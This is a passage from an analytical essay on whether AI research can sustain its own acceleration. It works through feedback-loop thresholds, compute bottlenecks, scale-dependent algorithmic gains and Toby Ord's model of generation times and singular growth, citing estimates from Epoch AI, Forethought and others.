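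In Burtsev's model, more money, staff or computing power can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is poor evidence that a loop can sustain itself. A loop can also cross the threshold some time before anyone notices an acceleration, because at first each gain is only slightly larger than the one before. The acceleration may later stop if the remaining discoveries become hard enough.

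In his model, an industry can cross the threshold even when no single company has. If two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined figure is 1.1. This makes Hanson's point that AI projects would learn from one another more formal, and it means that measurements inside one company could miss part of the feedback.

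### A calibration with real models

The derivation of r assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research labour. Cunningham and colleagues replace this with two steps that can, in principle, be measured separately. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities:

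return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is still r, but research effort now includes computing power to run experiments and AI researchers, as well as people. To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They put efficiency growth at threefold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also tripled. With growth rates measured in logarithms, r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

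They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They treat each extra point as the same proportional gain anywhere on the scale. Across many models, multiplying training computation by e (about 2.7) is associated with a rise of 6.5 points. They assume that improving algorithmic efficiency by the same factor has the same effect, so the last term is 6.5. Doubling efficiency is therefore worth 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

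They found almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency would double research effort, as in the simple model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

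To see how the actual figure compares, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that AI multiplied their output by four. Spread over 16 points, this is:

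ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

The three terms then multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points to reach that threshold.

Nearly every number in this calculation rests on weak evidence. The fourfold uplift comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The figure appeared in Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points do not describe exactly the same change. The uplift is also for engineers' work, which is only part of research effort. Epoch estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour had the same weight in research, quadrupling it would raise total effort by only about 60 percent.

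The return to research is just as uncertain. The threefold growth in efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ho later estimated tenfold growth a year across all stages of development, which would imply a higher return. But the return would be lower if research effort was growing much faster than threefold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

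The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest of Cunningham and colleagues' values.

| Change to the inputs | Effort gained per ECI point | Gain needed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 15.4% | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2 instead of 4 | 4.3% | 15.4% | 0.28 |
| Uplift of 1.4 instead of 4 | 2.1% | 15.4% | 0.14 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 2.9% | 15.4% | 0.19 |
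| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 8.7% | 7.3% | 1.18 |

The lower uplifts match the range technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026. With plausible inputs, the estimated feedback ranges from about one seventh of the strength AI progress needs to sustain its own acceleration to slightly more than enough. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, which is reasonable but far from certain.

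An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to have grown, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the effect started at zero in February 2025 and rose steadily, it would have to reach about 17 percent per point by the end to produce a fourfold uplift, which is above the threshold. The calculation is somewhat reassuring about the whole period, but much less so about the latest models. A company could learn more by randomly giving some teams a newer model and comparing how much the teams achieve.

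### Naam's case that the loop is much too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a firmer conclusion from the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. That puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.56 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If their other inputs are unchanged, a strength this low means that research effort rose by only about 30 to 60 percent over the 16 points. As the table shows, a modest uplift, or a large one confined to a third of research effort, would give a strength in that range. Naam's estimate is therefore quite possible, but no better established than the inputs.

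Naam still thinks AI will improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he warns that he could be underestimating it, as many forecasters have. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, called Naam's argument cogent but said it rested on many assumptions.

Naam also makes a broader case, summarised in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Naam argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and developers need exponentially more money and computing power to accelerate progress. He also sees no sign that progress has sped up.

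Diminishing returns are a weaker argument against an explosion than they appear, since chips show them too and still have an r of about five, far above the threshold. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that research spending per unit of AI progress has risen and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The rise in spending shows that β is positive, but it does not by itself show that β is larger than λ, as it would have to be to prevent an explosion.

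Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths forecasters had inferred from benchmarks. The forecasters' figures were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. AI research evidently involves a lot of untidy work that benchmarks leave out, which is a good reason not to convert benchmark scores directly into research output.

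However, task length is an indirect measure of the feedback loop. An AI that cannot finish a long project alone may still do most of the work if a person divides it into parts. A gap between benchmarks and real work also doesn't have to mean that the loop is weak. If task length doubled at the same rate in both, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lagged benchmarks by only about five doublings. Naam responds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That would be a serious problem for the forecasts if it continued, but four months at one company is a short record.

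His argument from the lack of acceleration also depends on how progress is measured. Garicano and Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, even as it became more expensive. And if Burtsev is right, a loop could already have crossed the threshold without visibly accelerating progress. A lack of visible acceleration would then rule out a strong loop, but it would not show that the loop is five or ten times too weak.

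### Easy gains that run out

All these estimates assume that returns diminish at the same rate for AI researchers as for human ones. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's "apple-picking" model, published in April 2026, suggests that they may diminish sooner for AI agents. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, agents quickly find the easy improvements, and further searching then yields very little.

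An experiment at METR showed this pattern. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1 percent of extra speed cost about $2,500 in labour. AI agents found their first improvements for less than that, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while additional human work kept producing gains. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where they stalled may not mean much.

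If this pattern is general, agents of a given ability have a much lower r than human researchers once the easy improvements are gone. In one of the feedback loops in Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms let the same chips run more agents. That loop would be weaker, because ten thousand agents would mostly find what a hundred had already found. The loop through capability would remain, because a better model might find improvements that the older one could not.

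Gains can also run out because AI improves only part of the system, which is another case of Amdahl's law. If training a model consists of two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one, the total computing power needed can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress may meet every condition for self-sustaining acceleration and then stall until AI learns to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with the basic design of new models.

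Dwarkesh Patel is much more optimistic about how many easy gains are left. In passages that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is now extremely good at. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel attributes such results to great persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks the same strengths would uncover many easy improvements in AI research.

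The NanoGPT result does not refute him. Human contributors had already searched that code for improvements, so it probably offered fewer easy gains than most of AI research does. But Patel's comparison also overlooks a difference between mathematics and engineering. Proving one theorem does not usually make the next one harder, whereas removing half the waste from a training process leaves only half as much to remove. AI could therefore find easy gains in many places and still use them up quickly. Progress would then come in bursts, and whether they added up to an acceleration would depend on how many gains each new model could find that the previous one had missed.

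## Computing power for experiments and training

Testing an idea in AI research usually means training or running a model on chips. Copying an AI system that does research produces more ideas without adding chips to test them on, and each copy uses some of the existing chips just to run. If human labour no longer limits AI research, computing power is the most likely next bottleneck.

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments that did not directly shape any model the company released. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, give similar proportions. OpenAI evidently could not predict which ideas would succeed without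 testing them. But these shares date from a time when skilled researchers were scarce, so they don't show how few experiments a company would need if it had millions of AI researchers to plan them.

### A ceiling on what extra researchers can add

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. Let K be experimental compute, L research labour (people and AI systems together), and F the research effort that the two produce:

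F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the inputs. The weight on compute is γ (gamma), so at the start, 1 percent more compute raises research effort by γ percent.

The formula looks forbidding, but it becomes simple when σ is one half:

F = 1 / (γ/K + (1−γ)/L)

Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so that research effort, F, also starts at 1. The number of AI researchers then grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. With ten times the labour, F is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82. With a thousand times the labour, it is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or just under 2. Even with unlimited labour, it is only 1/0.5 = 2. This is Amdahl's law again, because extra researchers cannot speed up the experiments.

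For any σ below one, the ceiling is (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). The table keeps the chips fixed and the weights equal.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | about 322,000 | no limit |

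With ten times the labour, the gains in each row are fairly similar. With a million times the labour, they range from a doubling to several hundred thousandfold. A small error in σ therefore hardly affects a forecast of the first year of automated research, but it could make a forecast of where that research ends up badly wrong.

Epoch AI's researchers used the formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They took a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing and concluded that any acceleration on fixed hardware would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument and finds a maximum speed of about six times today's, as in the table's second row.

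A ceiling on effort also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which was that the return to research, r, must exceed one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive separate conditions for each range of σ. In the notation used so far, they are:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
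| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

If ideas did get easier to find, a constant team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so they treat a σ below one as close to ruling out a software intelligence explosion. That is correct for unlimited growth but too strict for a very large, finite acceleration, because at a σ of 0.91 a millionfold increase in labour would still raise research effort about a hundredfold.

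### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and computing power that produces a given amount of research. If wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company would increase its computing power per employee by σ percent.

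Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on it. From this, the first version of the model estimates an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between labour and compute. If that estimate is right, the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grew, each experiment needed more compute, and its cost rose faster than wages. Experiments took a rising share of spending even as they became more expensive, which suggests that staff cannot replace them. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero.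 If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

It is hard to choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but the estimate collapsed when the size of training runs was added to the analysis. If the first version were right, the estimate should have stayed roughly the same.

The data have a more basic weakness, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no separate record of research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A constant ratio doesn't distort the first estimate, even if one third is the wrong figure. In the second version, however, this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so we can't learn much from the data about how well researchers replace experiments.

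Epoch AI's breakdown for the same company and year, with nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, also shows how much depends on what counts as research. Both estimates also treat all researchers as equally skilled, and the data come almost entirely from before AI systems did any of the work. The second estimate suggests that compute could be a severe bottleneck, but neither is reliable enough to use in a forecast.

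### Could better researchers manage with fewer chips?

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, expects the bottleneck to be weak. His best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Economists' estimates for other industries are mostly lower, but he gives several reasons not to rely on them.

Those estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. Most also measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods σ appears to be closer to one, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson takes this hypothesis from Charles Jones. A factory might take decades to make such a change, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

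AI researchers can also reduce their need for chips in ways that have no real equivalent in, say, a washing-machine factory. They can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one, choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and rewrite the software so that each run needs less computing power. More capable researchers should be better at all of this, and economic studies of adding more workers don't measure that benefit. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher from the median employee's level to the best employee's would speed up progress sixfold.

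Davidson adds that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs to research double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models. If developers use each efficiency gain to build more capable models on the same chips, a full-size experiment takes as much computing power as before, and the chips can run no more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms therefore have no effect on the number of full-size experiments.

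Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were a hard bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power during that time, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell considerably. The continued progress is good evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the research workforce grew many times over in the same years and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

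Davidson also argues that σ must be higher than most economists' estimates, because of the ceilings they imply. Under these estimates, unlimited AI labour would speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help, he finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. But he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, since nobody has ever observed one.

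The same formula limits how much extra chips could speed up a fixed number of researchers, and the limit looks absurdly low. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, unlimited computing power would make today's researchers at most 5.7 times faster. Yet with unlimited chips they could test every idea at full size and have a simple program search through billions of designs. Changing the weight does not remove the problem. If γ is 0.3 and σ is 0.83, unlimited labour with fixed chips gives a speed-up of 411 times, but unlimited chips with fixed labour give only 6.

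The formula is therefore unreliable far outside the range in which economists have tested it. This casts doubt on the sceptics' precise limits, but also on Davidson's argument, because he uses a case far outside that range to estimate σ.

Davidson expects computing power to have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but, despite his list of reasons, thinks it could have a large effect later. The table supports this. With a tenfold increase in labour, a σ of 0.83 gives almost the same speed-up as a σ of 1, but with a thousandfold increase, the lower value cuts the speed-up from 32 to 10. Allowing for the bottleneck, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware.

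### What counting compute does to the return to research

Even without a ceiling, a fixed stock of chips makes it harder for a feedback loop to sustain itself. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, calculated how much harder, using figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. In that period OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill put growth in algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year.

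They estimated that compute takes up about two thirds of research spending. If companies spend their money efficiently in a competitive market, this share equals γ. With growth rates in logarithms, the calculation is:

growth of research effort = (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

On these figures r is just below the threshold when labour and compute grow together. On fixed chips only labour can grow, so at a σ of one its share of the effort has to drive the whole loop:

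(1 − 0.67) × 0.96 = 0.32

Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to other estimates of r, which cuts each to a third. The central estimate for image recognition falls from 1.4 to just under 0.5. Any field would then need an r above 3 for progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips. Forethought's earlier report also allowed for fixed computing power but only halved its range. The weight on compute therefore matters a good deal even when people agree about σ. With a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6.

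The correction could be too severe because it assumes that better algorithms add to AI labour but not to the supply of useful experiments, an assumption Davidson rejects. If efficiency gains reduced the computing power needed per experiment by the same proportion, the correction would disappear. OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, including at universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting those inputs would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

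Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data will add little, and they recommend experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how many improvements each group finds. Another would check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far small experiments can replace big ones. A third would measure how much apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. The main obstacle is cost, because testing a method at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

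Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options. Companies could run the experiment with teams of AI agents instead of people. They could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

Asking managers about doubling might reveal the weight on compute, but it would reveal very little about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights, doubling labour while holding chips fixed raises effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, 41 percent if it is 1, and 47 percent if it is 2.58. No manager could guess accurately enough to distinguish these cases. An informative test would have to change the ratio of labour to chips at least tenfold, which is much easier with AI agents than with people.

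Regular figures from AI companies would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track three things, including how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Limited computing power could also hold back progress by restricting the size of training runs, not just the number of experiments. Some algorithms greatly improve efficiency in large training runs but barely improve it in small ones. If most past progress came from such algorithms, it depended on training runs getting larger and might not continue with a fixed stock of chips.

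In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations of the period in small models with ablation experiments, which remove a component and measure how much worse the result is. Together, these innovations accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. From the published literature, the team estimated that everything else contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. The combined gain at small scale was therefore less than a hundredfold, which left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

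The team then trained models of different sizes and found that much of the missing gain came from algorithms whose benefits increase with training compute. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the MIT FutureTech group, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to these scale-dependent innovations. Cunningham and colleagues put the annual gain at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models.

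Two later analyses also found fairly slow progress once scale is held fixed. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by the same group, estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small training runs. Better models made training 3.7 times more efficient over the six years, or about 24 percent a year, while better data made it 12 times more efficient.

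The value of r depends heavily on these figures. Cunningham and colleagues got an r of 1 by assuming threefold growth in both efficiency and research effort. If efficiency at a fixed scale grew only 1.6-fold, r would be about 0.43. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out better data, which AI researchers could also work on.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals the training compute, T, multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency, A, or T, whichever is smaller:

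capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 does not increase capability until T also grows. If AI progress worked this way, researchers with a fixed supply of chips could invent much better algorithms and gain nothing from them.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding may have another explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew that runs were getting larger. They had little reason to look for methods that only helped at a fixed size. If chips became scarce, researchers could look for better ways to use small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of response directed technical change.

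Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may therefore still be feasible with limited compute. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it at the relevant scale. Savings in small runs have always been useful because they make experiments cheaper, so researchers are unlikely to have ignored them entirely.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms lead people to overestimate r, but argues that the error is probably small. His example is mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. If the method is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor when researchers discover it, and 4 times as efficient once training runs have grown a thousandfold, someone who measures progress at the later date will credit the algorithm with a gain that came mostly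 from extra compute.

AI companies probably measure progress over much shorter periods, during which training runs grow far less. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the older algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms appear about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new algorithms and the old amount of compute. If matching that model with the old algorithms takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

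Davidson warns that all these numbers are invented. In logarithms, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties but enough to reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. He calls on companies to publish the figures that would settle the question. His argument also doesn't make estimates based on the whole period since 2012 reliable, because training runs grew enormously over that period. But an explosion would begin with today's large training runs, in which algorithms that need scale already work well, so the gains measured in tiny models are probably too pessimistic a guide.

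### Better algorithms came with more chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have probably also underestimated algorithmic efficiency, and with it r.

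Yet Kaplan also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His two statements are consistent if the algorithms that made training more efficient took a great deal of computing power to find. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how fast research compute grew. Still, the recent gains in algorithms came from companies that were adding chips very quickly, so those gains are weak evidence about what the same companies could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

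AI companies would also have good reason to keep adding chips after AI has taken over much of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times faster if compute stays fixed, 6.6 times faster if compute grows fourfold, and ten times faster if compute also grows tenfold.

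## How long each round of improvement takes

Even with plenty of chips, a discovery does not feed back into research immediately. An AI system that finds a better training method does not become more capable itself. Researchers, human or AI, first have to use the method to train a new model, which can then help make the next discovery. The time from one AI system to the better one it helps build is the generation time, which in Fermi's reactor kept growth slow even above the threshold.

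### What happens in a round

In each round, researchers find an improvement and test it, usually in small training runs. They then train the new model, check how it behaves and put it to work. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimated that training a leading model took about three months and that frontier releases came one to two years apart. Most of each round was therefore spent on the other steps, although researchers can keep looking for improvements during a training run.

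Other feedback loops are much slower, though a few are much faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives the figures below for lithography, pretraining and scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools.

| Feedback loop | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|
| People raise and educate new researchers | Two to three decades |
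| Engineers develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing (lithography) machines | Decades |
| Chipmakers double the number of transistors on a chip | About two years |
| Developers design better pretraining | Months |
| An AI agent improves its own scaffold | Seconds |

In the 25 years it takes to raise and educate a scientist, a company that completes one round of improvement a year produces 25 generations of models. If each generation were only 10 percent better than the last, the gains would compound to almost elevenfold.

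### Three kinds of growth

Ord begins with the continuous equations that economists use for RSI, in which the rate of improvement depends on the current level of capability, A:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant, and the exponent p determines the type of growth. Growth is exponential if p is one and slower than exponential if p is lower. If p is above one, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, so it passes every finite level before a fixed date. Ord calls this singular growth. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, Jones's equation gives p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above one exactly when the return to research, r, is above one.

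In this family of equations, anything faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a result of the formula, with a counterexample:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Under this equation the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, with each step taking the same amount of time. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

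To tell the two apart, Ord adds up the time needed for each small gain. If A improves at a rate f(A), a gain of dA takes time dA/f(A), and growth is singular only if the total time for all gains up to infinity is finite. The total is one unit of time for A² starting from 1, and infinite for A × log(A).

Ord can imagine A × log(A) describing real research if the number of AI researchers grows with A and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community gets larger. But in continuous models this is a narrow case, because a small change in how quickly ideas get harder to find would produce a different pattern of growth.

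He is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. An equation whose solution reaches infinity in finite time can still describe the early part of a rise better than an exponential does, just as an exponential describes the early part of many processes that later level off.

### Gains that arrive one round at a time

A continuous equation lets every gain, however small, speed up research immediately. Ord compares real feedback to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are too short to matter there, but in AI research they can last months. His own model therefore proceeds in rounds:

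A after the next round = A + f(A)

Suppose that f(A) is A², that A starts at 1 and that a round takes a year. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. In the version with rounds, A has only reached 2 by then, and it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next four years. With rounds of fixed length, growth can be faster than exponential, but no choice of f can make A infinite by a given date, because only a finite number of rounds can finish by then and each adds a finite amount.

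Singular growth becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that it needs two things:

- The lengths of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- Capability grows without limit as the rounds go on, though each round may add only a constant or even a shrinking amount.

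Meeting one condition with room to spare cannot make up for failing the other. The next table compares four ways later rounds might shorten, all starting with A at 1 and a first round of six months.

| Later rounds | First four rounds, in months | Rounds finished in two years | A after two years, if each round doubles it | A after two years, if each round adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same length | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
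| Halve until they reach one month | 6, 3, 1.5, 1 | 16 | 65,536 | 17 |
| Shrink slowly (round n takes 6/n months) | 6, 3, 2, 1.5 | 30 | About 1 billion | 31 |
| Halve every time | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | No limit | Infinite after 12 months | Infinite after 12 months |

In the last row, the rounds add up to 6 ÷ (1 − ½) = 12 months, as in the example of chip designers who run on their own chips. Even a gain of 1 per round is then enough for singular growth. In the slowly shrinking case, the thirtieth round takes only six days. The total time still grows without limit as rounds are added, so growth is faster than exponential but not singular. The roboticist Hans Moravec, refining the chip-designer argument, found that growth becomes singular if the rounds shrink slightly faster than this. If the machines of round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, instead of n times, all the rounds together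 take less than ten months.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show that the boundary between singular and non-singular growth is sharp but can matter little in practice. Let A start at 1 and the first round take a year. In the first case, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A reaches 2,048 after 22 months and a number with 620 digits after 25, but growth is not singular. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, and A becomes infinite in the 101st year, but it takes almost nine years to reach 10 and is only about 70 after fifty years. Over the next decade, the first case would be far more worrying.

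### What Ord's result rules out

Ord's theorem rules out singular growth if rounds have a minimum length. He thinks such a minimum is very likely, because each feedback loop has some step that takes time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that the innovation cycle will shrink from months to "literally seconds", as AI continuously rewrites its own code. Ord accepts that some loops already take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably run out of improvements soon.

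The result also changes how to read forecasts based on doubling times, such as the earlier table in which the tenth doubling of efficiency took five days at an r of 1.4. A doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain. If yearly rounds multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three, even though each round still takes a year. Five-day doublings therefore require either very short rounds or very large gains per round.

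Growth could still be very fast. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over, rounds shorten towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, though much steeper than before, and it eventually levels off as A approaches some ceiling. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If it only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

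Ord's argument also makes an explosion harder to detect. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the continuous models would suggest singular growth. But this pattern could continue forever without an asymptote, even though it would multiply capability about 310-fold in the first year. Weak returns now could also be followed by strong ones later. Ord would count a measured elasticity above one, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues use, as only limited evidence of an explosion. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

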